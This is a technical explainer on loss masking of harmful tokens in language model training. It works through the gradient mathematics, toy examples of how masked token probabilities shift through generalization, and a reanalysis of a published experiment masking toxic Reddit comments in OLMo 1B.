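# Loss masking as abstention from learning rather than active suppression

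## What a loss mask changes in training and what it leaves alone

Loss masking trains a language model on a text without training it to produce every word. The developer picks out certain words, perhaps because they are abusive or private, and excludes predictions of those words from the score that training tries to improve. The words stay in the model's input, so it still learns to predict what comes after them.

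Developers have a reason to mask harmful text rather than take the cruder step of deleting it from the training data. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that deletion leaves a model worse at recognising such text and responding to it sensibly. Masking is meant to produce a model that understands abusive text without having been trained to write it.

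Masking an insult removes the training signal to predict that word at that point in the text, but does not train the model to avoid it. How probable the insult is after training depends on how probable it was before and on what the model learns from the rest of the text.

### Next-token prediction and its gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a hypothetical model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

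The network does not compute these probabilities directly. For each token v it first computes a raw score, the logit z(v), which can be any number. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Token probabilities must add up to one, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits don't change.

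Training compares the prediction with the token x that the text actually contains. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p(x), which is zero when the model was certain of x and grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero. Written out with the softmax, it is

ℓ = −z(x) + log Σᵤ exp(z(u))

and differentiating it gives the gradient on the logits:

∂ℓ/∂z(x) = p(x) − 1

∂ℓ/∂z(v) = p(v), for every other token v

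A course note from the University of Toronto derives the same expression for a simple classifier and shows that it is zero when the predicted probability equals the target. Ordinary training moves against the gradient, so at a given position it raises the observed token's logit, by more the lower its predicted probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the text in the textbook example continues with "all", the gradient is −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that", which sum to zero.

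### The masked loss

Ordinary training adds up the losses of all tokens in a text. A loss mask gives each loss a weight m, which is either 1 or 0:

L = Σᵢ mᵢ ℓᵢ

The logits at position i enter no loss except ℓᵢ. Writing y for the target, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest, the gradient on them is therefore

∂L/∂zᵢ(v) = mᵢ (pᵢ(v) − yᵢ(v))

When mᵢ = 0, this gradient is exactly zero for every token in the vocabulary, so the loss at that position makes the harmful token neither more nor less likely. An unmasked token's gradient fades only as the model comes to predict that token well. The gradient for a masked insult is zero whether the model gives it a probability of one in two or one in a million, so if the insult was already far too likely, the loss at its own position does nothing to correct that.

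In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, a developer can mask a target by overwriting it with a reserved number, −100 by default. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, such a target "does not contribute to the input gradient". In a thread on the library's forum titled *Cross entropy ignore _index with class probabilities*, one user printed the gradients for three predictions over five classes, with two of the three masked. The gradients for the two masked predictions were all zero. Those for the unmasked prediction were 0.0979, 0.1573, −0.8633, 0.5849 and 0.0232. The negative value is for the observed class, and the four positive values add up to the same magnitude.

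Masking some tokens can also increase the weight of the others. By default, PyTorch averages the loss over the unmasked targets, so if a developer masks a tenth of the tokens in a batch, each remaining token weighs about 11% more than it would without the mask. Summing the losses instead of averaging them avoids this, but many training scripts average.

Loss masking can be confused with the masking used to train "masked language models" such as BERT. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, that training hides a word and has the model guess it from the words on both sides. With a loss mask, the model can still read the word but is not trained to predict it.

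### Why "no gradient" is too strong

With a loss mask, the logits at a masked position get no gradient, but most of the network behind them still gets one. The common shorthand that masked tokens get no gradient is therefore only partly true.

Current language models are transformers, which build a series of hidden states (long vectors of numbers) above each token, layer by layer. Attention lets each position draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. The model predicts each token from the hidden state above the previous token. A token's own hidden state helps predict the next token and, through attention, later ones. Gradients travel back along the same routes. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) shows that, for a single attention head, the gradient reaching an earlier token's value vector (what the head passes forward from that token) is the sum of the gradients at later positions,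 each multiplied by the attention weight that position places on the token. If a later position places an attention weight of 0.3 on an insult, 0.3 times the gradient at that position flows back into the insult's value vector, whether or not the developer masked the insult.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the whole gradient into three parts, defined relative to a single hidden state. The "direct" part comes from the prediction made at that state. The "pre-cached" part comes from later predictions that attend to the state. The "shared" part doesn't pass through the state, but it changes parameters that the network uses at every position. Masking the prediction made from a hidden state removes the direct part, while the unmasked losses still contribute pre-cached and shared gradients.

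*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) expresses much the same split as a formula, in which a token's total gradient is the gradient of its own loss plus a term for each later loss that flows back to it. The method uses this total to score how valuable each token is for fine-tuning, then masks the low-scoring tokens. The mask removes only a token's own loss, so the terms from later losses remain for the tokens that scored lowest.

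The design that Wang and colleagues propose keeps this leftover gradient on purpose. According to the caption of their diagram, training optimises a masked token's hidden state only to help generate the low-risk tokens through attention. This is true inside a masked span, but the last harmful token's hidden state is also used to predict the unmasked token that follows, so that token's loss acts on it directly. A model trained with an isolated insult masked therefore still gets the full, ordinary training signal for what to write straight after the insult.

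To test how much the pre-cached part of the leftover gradient accomplishes, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained transformers while blocking all gradient from later losses to earlier hidden states. On an artificial task that required the network to prepare numbers in advance, the normalised error rose from below 0.1 to about 1, little better than always answering zero. On natural language, blocking the gradient hurt performance much less in small models of the GPT-2 class, though the effect became noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

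Rofin and colleagues measured all three parts in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next, so the direct gradient doesn't train the network to track them, but the network still tracked them, though less well. For those squares, the 95% intervals for each part's influence were −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct part, which includes zero; 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part; and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. The experiment didn't use a loss mask, but a masked span is in a similar situation because it lacks the direct signal and still has the other two. In Othello, the larger of those two contributions came through the shared parameters.

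Shared parameters also alter the predictions at a masked position, and for the question of harmful continuations that matters more than the hidden states do. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result, the change on one input after a small training step on another is, to a first approximation, a product of the trained example's loss gradient and a matrix that expresses how strongly the network's parameters couple the two inputs, with a further factor that converts logits into log-probabilities. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) works with the same idea in logits and sums over all the trained tokens s. Put the mask into that sum and it becomes

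Δzᵢ ≈ η Σₛ mₛ M(i←s) (yₛ − pₛ)

where η is the step size and M(i←s) is the coupling from position s to position i. The weight mₛ switches off masked positions as sources of change. No weight mᵢ stands in front of the sum. A masked position therefore goes on receiving whatever change comes from the unmasked ones.

From here on, "generalization" means this transfer, a change in predictions at one position that comes from training on others. It can raise or lower the probability of a masked token. If the labelling classifier missed an insult in a second comment, training on it will tend to raise the insult's probability at the masked position in the first. Training on polite replies in similar contexts will tend to lower that probability by raising the logits of competing tokens. Where the coupling is close to zero, the probability barely changes. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this kind of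 spillover contributes to some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning, when phrases or facts from the trained answer to one question turn up in the answer to another. The effect on a masked token varies by case, and a small worked example can show the possible outcomes exactly.

### Target role and context role

Nearly every token has two roles in training. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls them the target role, in which the model learns to predict the token, and the context role, in which the model learns to use the token when predicting later ones. A loss mask removes the target role but leaves the context role in place.

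Yuan and colleagues separated the roles of context and target by keeping two copies of the training text, one for the model to read as context and one for it to predict. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens with wrong ones in one copy or both. Some replacements were random, and others were predictable, meaning plausible words that a small language model had ranked between tenth and fiftieth for that position. They measured damage as the resulting rise in cross-entropy on clean, unseen text. In GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on 9 billion tokens, predictable replacements did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. The same reversal appeared in two other model families, SmolLM2 and Qwen3.

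They then tested a loss mask under ideal conditions. The corruption was predictable and appeared in both roles, as it would in real dirty data, and the mask covered exactly the corrupted positions, without the mistakes a classifier would make. The mask recovered −13% of the damage in GPT-2 and −0.3% in SmolLM2, so the masked GPT-2 ended up slightly worse than the GPT-2 trained on all the errors, and the masked SmolLM2 ended up about level with its unmasked counterpart.

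Flagging the corrupted tokens worked much better than masking them, using the same list of positions. Yuan and colleagues kept every loss and added a learned marker to the input representation of each corrupted token, so that later predictions could account for its unreliability. This flag recovered 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Flags on randomly chosen positions recovered nothing in GPT-2, the only model where they ran that check, so the gain came from knowing where the errors were. Masking used the same information to remove the corrupted tokens as targets, when the problem was their role as context. The wrong words still fed into every later prediction as if they were correct, and the model lost a tenth of its training targets without getting correct ones in their place.

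The −13% comes from measuring how well the models predicted clean text, not how often they generated the corrupted words, so it doesn't show that masking fails to keep words out of a model's output. A mask could make a model generate those words less often while recovering none of the damage. The corruption is also a poor stand-in for harmful text in one respect, because a randomly placed wrong word often clashes with what follows it, while an insult in an angry comment usually fits its surroundings. In both cases, though, a masked token still influences later predictions, whether that influence helps or harms them.

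### Silence, pressure and an anchor

A developer who has located a harmful token can do other things with its loss than drop it. An unlikelihood loss replaces −log p(x) with −log(1 − p(x)), which is close to zero while the token is improbable and grows as its probability approaches one. Wang and colleagues tested this beside the mask, as a second version of the same method. A KL penalty instead compares the model's whole predicted distribution with that of a fixed reference model, often the starting model (the model as it stood before the run), and grows as the two drift apart. The direct effect of each choice shows in the gradient on the harmful token's own logit, where q(x) is the probability under the reference model:

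| Treatment of the harmful token x | Loss at its position | Gradient on its logit | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p(x) | p(x) − 1 | pushes it up |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | none |
| Unlikelihood loss | −log(1 − p(x)) | p(x) | pushes it down |
| KL penalty, weighted by the reference's probabilities | Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) | p(x) − q(x) | pulls it back towards q(x) |

Only the KL penalty discourages the probability from moving away from where it was. A mask adds no push of its own, but the probability at a masked position can still change when training on other tokens updates the shared parameters. If that training doubles the probability of a masked insult, the masked loss does not increase. A KL penalty at that position would have resisted the change.

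### As likely as before what?

Whether a masked continuation is "as likely as before" depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are possible, and they can lead to contradictory answers about the same model.

The simplest baseline is the starting model. The probability of the continuation in some context is measured before and after the run. The difference reflects everything the run did, including the effect of text unrelated to the mask. This baseline suits fine-tuning, where the starting model already writes fluent text. It is nearly useless for training from scratch, because the starting model has random weights and spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each gets about 0.002%, and almost any common English word will be more likely than that by the end of training.

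Comparing a masked run with ordinary training on the same text isolates the effect of the mask. The two runs differ only in whether the harmful tokens count towards the loss and, if the script averages the loss, in how much weight the other tokens get. The masked model should usually produce harmful continuations less often than the ordinarily trained one, since ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens that the mask excludes. But it may still produce them as often as it did before training, or more often.

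A developer choosing between masking and filtering needs to compare the masked model with one that never saw the harmful text but otherwise had the same training. Any difference between the two then comes from the masked model having read that text as context. How the developer filters the text affects the comparison, because deleting whole documents also removes the harmless sentences around the harmful ones, while deleting only the flagged sentences leaves gaps.

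The effect of masking depends on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an insult had a 2% probability in some context before the run and 3% after masked training. Ordinary training would have raised it to 10%, and the same run without the abusive comments would have lowered it to 1%. After masked training, the insult is then 50% more likely than in the starting model, 70% less likely than after ordinary training, and three times as likely as after the run without the comments.

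Published experiments seldom include all three baselines. Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint of the open model OLMo 1B from near the end of its training and mixed toxic Reddit comments into the last 1,020 steps. They trained one comparison model on all of this data in the ordinary way. Two others were trained without the toxic sentences. One finished its original training with no added Reddit text, and the other had only the non-toxic Reddit sentences added. They did not include the starting checkpoint in the comparison, so the experiment can show how masking the toxic text differs from training on it or leaving it out, but not whether masked training made toxic text more or less likely than it was at the start.

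## A worked example: the probability a masked continuation ends up with

A model with only three possible next tokens can be solved by hand. The tokens here are H, a harmful word; B, a benign word; and O, everything else. In the training text, one context occurs ten times, followed three times by H, five times by B and twice by O. These numbers are invented, but the formulas hold for any vocabulary.

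### The best solution of the masked loss

Under ordinary training, the best a model can do is to predict each token as often as it occurs, here 30%, 50% and 20%. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, state this for any collection of contexts, with no limit on what the network can express. A loss mask changes only the counts. If u(x) is the number of times that x follows the context unmasked, the total loss in that context is

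L = −Σₓ u(x) log p(x)

Let U be the number of unmasked continuations, and q(x) = u(x)/U the share of them that x makes up. Then

L/U = −Σₓ q(x) log q(x) + Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

Training cannot change the sum that contains only q. The other sum is the KL divergence between q and the model's prediction p, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The best prediction is therefore the data's distribution over unmasked continuations. With H masked, this distribution assigns 0 to H, 5/7 (71%) to B, and 2/7 (29%) to O.

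Training with the mask lowers the probability of H here, even though the three masked positions contribute no gradient. This happens because H competes with the token that actually follows at the seven other occurrences. If the model starts at the data's own frequencies, the gradient averaged over all ten occurrences is 0.21 for H, −0.15 for B and −0.06 for O, so a training step lowers the logit for H and raises the other two. B and O are unmasked alternatives, meaning harmless continuations that the model does train on in the same context or a similar one. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the incentive to generate a token is enough to discourage a model from producing it. That is right in this context only because the model also trains on B and O.

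Deleting the three occurrences of H from the data, along with whatever follows them, would give the same best prediction in this context. The only difference is that the masked model still trains on the text after H.

H's probability never reaches exactly zero in a finite training run, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) analyzes a model with fixed context vectors, where only the output weights are trained. The differences between the logits of tokens that occur as targets settle at finite values, and B's logit ends up log(2.5), or about 0.92, above O's. The gap between those tokens and one that never occurs as a target keeps growing, provided the context vectors are distinct enough to allow it.

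H's probability also approaches zero slowly, because the downward push on H is proportional to that probability. With steps of size 1 applied directly to the logits, it falls from 30% to 23% after one step, 8% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. A short fine-tuning run may stop well before the best solution.

Classifiers also fail to flag some harmful text, and the model trains on those spans as usual. If the classifier misses a tenth of the H's, the best prediction for H is 0.03/0.73, or 4%. If it misses half, the best prediction is 18%. The same miss rate leaves H with a higher probability in contexts where harmful continuations are more common. If H makes up 90% of the data in a context, missing a tenth of the H's gives a best prediction of 47%.

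### When every continuation is masked

If H follows a context all ten times and the developer masks all ten, U is zero, and so is the loss, whatever the model predicts. A prediction of 99% for H does as well as a prediction of 1%, so the probability the model gives H depends only on its starting weights and its training elsewhere.

A single missed span changes that. If the classifier flags 99 of 100 H's in such a context, the one it missed is the only target left, so the best prediction for H is 100%, as under ordinary training. The mask just makes the model learn this more slowly, because the averaged gradient is a hundredth of the size.

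This case is common because a language model's context is usually everything in the document so far, and a run of several hundred tokens seldom occurs twice. Thrampoulidis's analysis relies on contexts that recur many times with different continuations, which is realistic for short contexts. Halfway through a Reddit comment, however, the context has typically occurred once, with one continuation. If the developer masks that continuation, no other continuation in the data takes probability from it in exactly that context. Any such effect has to come from training on contexts that the network treats as similar, so it depends on how the network generalizes.

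### Masking words and masking sentences

Which alternatives remain unmasked depends on how much text each label covers. Wang and colleagues labelled whole sentences. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1, and their masked model got no loss from any token in a sentence scoring above 0.0001. Harmless words in those sentences were therefore excluded as training targets along with the insults.

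Suppose a small data set has ten sentences, three of them toxic. Two of the toxic sentences open with "You", as does one of the seven clean ones. Under ordinary training, the best estimate of the probability that a sentence opens with "You" is 3/10, or 30%. With the toxic sentences masked, it is 1/7, or 14%. Masking more than halves the probability of a harmless word because that word was more common in the masked sentences than in the clean ones.

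The three sentences continue differently after "You". Only the clean continuation is a target, so the model's best prediction gives it all the probability, and the probabilities of the words that begin the two toxic continuations fall towards zero. But a prefix such as "You stupid" occurs only in toxic sentences, so every continuation of it is masked and the loss does not depend on what the model predicts there.

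A sentence mask therefore has a direct effect only where a toxic sentence diverges from clean ones. This can still make the whole sentence much rarer. Say the starting model opens with "You" 30% of the time, then picks a toxic second word 67% of the time, and then completes the insult half the time, so it produces the whole insult 10% of the time. If training lowers the first two probabilities to 14% and 10% and leaves the last at 50%, the whole insult's probability falls to 0.7%. But if a user types the first two words, the model still completes the insult half the time.

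*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work finding that a model's first generated token largely determines how safely it responds. This would favour a mask that makes toxic openings rarer, but the mask helps much less when the prompt already contains a toxic opening.

Masking only the insulting words leaves "You" at 30% and trains the model on the whole lead-in, such as "You are such a". If some clean sentences share that lead-in and continue with "good friend", the insult loses probability to "good". If none do, the model learns to write the lead-in as often as it appears in the data but gets no training on how to finish it. The word mask preserves more ordinary language, but the model also more often reaches a point where only generalization keeps it from writing the insult.

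### How training in one context changes another

We can also compute the effect of generalization if the model is simple enough. Let the network turn each context into a fixed hidden vector h, and let each token v have an output vector w(v). The logit is their dot product, z(v) = w(v)·h. Training changes only the output vectors.

Take two contexts, c1 and c2, and train on one token at c1. The gradient on the logits there is p₁(v) − y₁(v), the prediction minus the target. Since z(v) = w(v)·h₁, the gradient on each output vector is that same number times h₁. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the output vector by

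Δw(v) = −η (p₁(v) − y₁(v)) h₁

The output vectors are shared by all contexts, so the logits at c2 change as well:

Δz₂(v) = Δw(v)·h₂ = −η (p₁(v) − y₁(v)) (h₁·h₂)

The change at c2 is the error at c1 multiplied by how similar the two hidden vectors are, and masking c2 does not prevent this change.

At c2, a masked position, the model predicts H, B and O with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At c1, which is trained, it predicts them with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The learning rate is 1 and the hidden vectors have length 1, so their dot product lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the probability of H at c2 after a single step.

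| What the model trains on | Similarity to c2 | Change in the logits of H, B and O at c2 | H at c2, from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H at c2 itself (ordinary training) | 1 | +0.40, −0.30, −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Nothing related (H at c2 masked) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| B at c1 | 0.8 | −0.24, +0.40, −0.16 | 0.47 |
| A missed H at c1 | 0.8 | +0.56, −0.40, −0.16 | 0.79 |
| B at c1 | −0.5 | +0.15, −0.25, +0.10 | 0.67 |

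The mask at c2 is the same in the last four rows, but H's final probability ranges from 0.47 to 0.79. The final row differs from the others because its hidden vectors point in partly opposite directions, so training on the harmless word makes the harmful one more likely.

The missed H at c1 also raises the probability of H at c2 more than training on H at c2 would have. The model already gave H a probability of 0.60 at c2, so the error there was only 0.40. The error at c1 is 0.70, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.56, which is still larger. A missed span therefore has the most influence where the model gave harmful text a low probability.

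Harmless text in the same context can outweigh a missed H. If a single step combines one missed H and one B at c1, the probability of H at c2 goes to 0.69. With one missed H and two B's, it goes to 0.56, a little below where it started. Over many steps, the effect depends on how H's share of the trained targets at c1 compares with the probability the model gives H there. If the share is lower, training pushes H's logit down at c1 and at every context similar to it, and the missed spans weaken this push but don't reverse it.

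In this model, small transfers add up, and the total change in the logits at c2 is always the similarity times the total change at c1, however many steps training takes. Suppose training at c1 eventually brings the prediction there to 0.01 for H, 0.70 for B and 0.29 for O. With a similarity of 0.8, H at c2 falls from 0.60 to 0.07, even though the model never trained on anything at c2. With a similarity of 0.2, it falls only to 0.41.

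### The published decomposition

The general version of this formula, for a network in which every parameter can change, is the result of Ren and Sutherland introduced earlier. For a step on input xᵤ, the change in the log-probabilities at another input xₒ is

Δ log π(xₒ) = −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ) + a remainder of order η²

G is the prediction minus the target at the trained input, the same error as in the example. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a matrix built from the gradients of the logits at the two inputs. When only the output vectors are trained, K is the identity matrix multiplied by h₁·h₂. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the weighted average change, with the current prediction as the weights.

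For B trained at c1, the logit of H at c2 changes by −0.24 and the weighted average change is −0.04, so the formula gives a change of −0.20 in the log-probability of H. The predicted new probability is 0.49, and the exact value is 0.47. For the missed H, the formula predicts 0.86, well above the exact 0.79. A learning rate of 1 is too large a step for the approximation to be accurate. It works better for the small steps of real training, but the predicted changes must then be summed over thousands of steps while K changes. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during the run, and they check this in experiments.

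Ren and Sutherland also measured what happens to text that a model doesn't train on. They fine-tuned models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, and tracked the probability of various other answers to 500 of the questions. Answers resembling the trained one, such as paraphrases and the answer that human raters had liked less, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Scrambled words became less likely throughout. Their explanation is that training on one answer also raises the probability of similar answers, but this effect weakens as the errors shrink, until the competition for probability outweighs it.

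These experiments did not mask any harmful text, but a masked answer is much like the untrained answers in them. Its probability could rise early in a training run and fall later, so the result of a single measurement may depend on when the developer takes it.

In the same experiments, Ren and Sutherland tracked answers that belonged to other questions in the training set, a case similar to the missed span. These answers kept gaining probability as responses to the wrong question because the model was training on them directly elsewhere, which raised their probability enough to offset the competition. Similarly, if the classifier missed a toxic reply under one post, the model could become more likely to produce that reply under other posts.

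### When a harmless word raises a harmful one

The simple model trains only the output vectors and leaves out the deeper layers, where most of the parameters are. In the table, training on B in a similar context always lowers H. When the deeper layers are trained too, the hidden vectors can also change, so training on B does not necessarily lower H.

The gradient on the hidden vector at c1 is Σᵥ (p₁(v) − y₁(v)) w(v). A training step therefore moves that vector towards the output vector of the trained token, and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model predicted. Suppose the output vectors are now fixed, and the deeper layers move the hidden vector at c2 in the same direction, 0.8 times as far. The logits at c2 then change by

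Δz₂(v) = 0.8 η Σᵤ (w(v)·w(u)) (y₁(u) − p₁(u))

where u runs over the vocabulary. If the three output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, this gives the same result as before, and training on B at c1 takes H at c2 from 0.60 to 0.47. But suppose that B is a mild word whose output vector is close to that of the insult H, with a dot product of 0.9. Then raising B carries H up with it, and H stays at 0.60. If c2 had started at 1% for H, 4% for B and 95% for O, H would have risen to 1.3%, whereas with output vectors at right angles it would have fallen to 0.9%.

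A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a hidden vector has only thousands of dimensions, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that with too few dimensions, any setting of the weights will give the wrong distribution in at least one context, though which context can depend on the weights. A model may therefore be unable to reach the masked optimum in every context at once. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to get the probability of the most likely token arbitrarily close to its correct value. That guarantee doesn't cover unlikely tokens, and harmful words are usually unlikely.

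Godey and Artzi also measured how limited hidden dimensions distort training. In five families of language models, between 95% and 99% of the size of the logit gradient was lost in backpropagation to the hidden vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the remaining gradient had the right sign for the observed token but looked much like noise for improbable tokens. The probability of a rare harmful word may therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what the surrounding text would suggest.

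In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues call two tokens entangled when raising the probability of one raises that of the other, which they trace to the shortage of dimensions. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. However, this effect came from a prompt, not from training.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) first fine-tuned a copy of Pythia-410M to favour one word, such as "seven". He then trained a second copy to match the first one's predictions on random text, with "seven" left out of the loss. The second copy's probability of "seven" on ordinary prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The words that gained most, including "eight", "nine" and "six", had output vectors similar to that of "seven".

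Further runs suggest that those neighbours are the cause. When the 5, 20 or 100 closest ones were also left out of the loss, the final probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 respectively. Leaving out the same number of random words of similar frequency made no difference. The effect was just as strong when Madl froze the output vectors, so the deeper layers must have carried it, as in the formula above. He also tried adding probability to the neighbours in the training target, without the biased teacher. The excluded word's probability rose to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on how much he added.

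For a developer masking slurs, this suggests that training on milder insults could keep the slurs probable. But the size of Madl's effect may not carry over, because he deliberately skewed his training targets towards the neighbours, and ordinary text isn't skewed this way. He also removed the word from the loss altogether, so nothing pushed it down as its probability grew. A loss mask removes the loss only at chosen positions. At all other positions, the harmful word still competes with the target word, and the loss pushes it down harder as it becomes more probable.

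Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a related effect in preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one answer over another. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". In their analysis, the tokens that gain probability are those whose output vectors align with the preferred answer's output vector minus the rejected answer's. Preference training explicitly pushes the rejected answer down and masking does not, so the result is evidence for the role of output vectors but not for what masking does.

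Researchers disagree about how far output vectors explain transfer in general. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that hidden preferences can pass from one model to another without entanglement across the vocabulary, through a few tokens on which differently biased teachers would disagree. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, repeated the animal-and-number prompts on two sizes of Llama 3.1. The similarity of the output vectors correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.19 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Madl himself found a much smaller effect when he trained on number sequences, where the excluded digit reached a probability of only 0.017. Overlapping output vectors are one way a masked word can gain probability from harmless text, but there is no good reason to think they are the main one.

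### Weight decay and the optimizer

Weight decay can move a masked prediction even when no related text is trained, because it shrinks the weights a little at every step, whatever the loss. If it shrinks the output vectors by 10% in total and nothing else changes, every logit shrinks by 10% and the prediction becomes flatter. At c2, H falls from 0.60 to 0.58. If H had started at 0.01, with B at 0.04 and O at 0.95, it would have risen to 0.015. Weight decay also halts the growth in weights that would take H towards zero, so training never reaches the masked optimum.

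The formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current batch. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps a running average of past gradients. With a common setting, a gradient still counts for 90% as much one step later, so the weights can keep moving in the direction set by earlier batches even when the current batch contains only masked tokens. Adam also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A small error can then produce almost as large a step as a big one, and the change at c2 is no longer proportional to the error at c1.

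## Toxic Reddit comments masked in a 1-billion-parameter model

In a real network, missed spans, unmasked alternatives and transfer between contexts all act at once, and a three-token calculation cannot show their combined effect. Wang and colleagues measured it for toxic Reddit comments and concluded that masking makes a model better at recognising toxic text without making it produce more of it. The evidence for better recognition is good, but the conclusion about production depends on the baseline, because the masked model does produce more toxic text than a model that never read the comments.

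### Four ways of training on the same comments

Wang and colleagues continued training OLMo 1B for about 4 billion tokens. About 212 million of those tokens (5%) came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. According to the classifier, 34 million of these were in definitely toxic sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones, and the remaining 97 million or so in low-risk ones.

The mask covered both the possibly toxic and the definitely toxic sentences. The masked model therefore processed all 212 million tokens but had no loss on 54% of them. Most of the masked text was only possibly toxic.

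| Model | Toxic and possibly toxic sentences | Low-risk Reddit sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent |
| Low-risk | absent | read and predicted |
| Toxic (ordinary training) | read and predicted | read and predicted |
| Masked | read only | read and predicted |

Wang and colleagues trained each of these models, and the unlikelihood version, three times.

The low-risk model helps separate the possible causes of a change in toxicity. The masked model differs from it only in that its input also included the flagged sentences. Unlike the low-risk model, the control was not trained on the other Reddit sentences, including any toxic ones that the classifier missed. Averaging the loss gives the unmasked tokens extra weight, but this matters little here because only 3% of the tokens in the whole run were masked.

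Wang and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily a language model produces toxic text. Each model completed the prompts by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to identify toxic comments in CivilComments, a labelled collection. The probe did better when the masked model had read more toxic text.

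### More masked text, more toxic completions

The control produced the least toxic completions. The masked model's completions were more toxic, but much less so than those of the model trained on everything. Wang and colleagues give the toxicity scores only in charts, so the order of the models is clearer than the exact differences between their scores.

A set of shorter runs varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, or 2% to 32% of each run. Each run lasted 1 billion tokens and used a single random seed. (Wang and colleagues write that they trained four models per method, but they list five amounts.) Toxicity rose with the amount of toxic text under both ordinary training and masking, but much less under masking.

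Models with more masked toxic text in their training data tended to produce more toxic text, whereas active suppression should have made them produce less. Each amount was tested with only one run, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, so any single result is weak evidence. A rise across several amounts is harder to attribute to chance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with OLMo 1B's architecture from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered set of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on C4 alone scored 31.15 for toxicity on 3,000 prompts from the same collection. With 4chan making up 10% of the data, the score was 46.08. These scores can't be applied directly to the Reddit experiment, which used an already trained model, a different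 forum and a much smaller share of toxic text. They do show that, at this model size, ordinary training on abuse has a large effect for a mask to prevent.

Masking avoided most of the toxicity that ordinary training on the Reddit text added, but the masked model still generated more toxic text than a control that never saw the Reddit text. The claim that masking does not increase toxic generation is therefore too strong when the control is the baseline, and the shorter runs contradict it for larger amounts of toxic text.

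No toxicity score is available for the starting checkpoint, so the nearest substitute is the control, which was trained for the same number of steps on OLMo's original data. If those steps barely changed the control's toxicity, masked training left the model somewhat more toxic than it was at the start. The control's toxicity may have drifted during training, so a direct comparison with the starting model could come out differently. But nothing in the results suggests that masking pushed toxicity below its starting level.

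### Why masking did not hold toxicity still

The gap between the masked model and the control must come from the tokens that counted towards the loss. Some of those tokens may have been in toxic sentences that the classifier missed. Others were in harmless sentences that were written in the style of angry Reddit threads or that the model learned to predict from the masked abuse before them.

Filters let some toxic text through. C4's developers removed pages using a list of bad words, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that a similar list flagged only 0.01% of the remaining documents, while a trained classifier flagged 5.75%. Some of those will be false alarms, because the classifier judged each sentence separately and one flagged sentence was enough to count the whole document as toxic.

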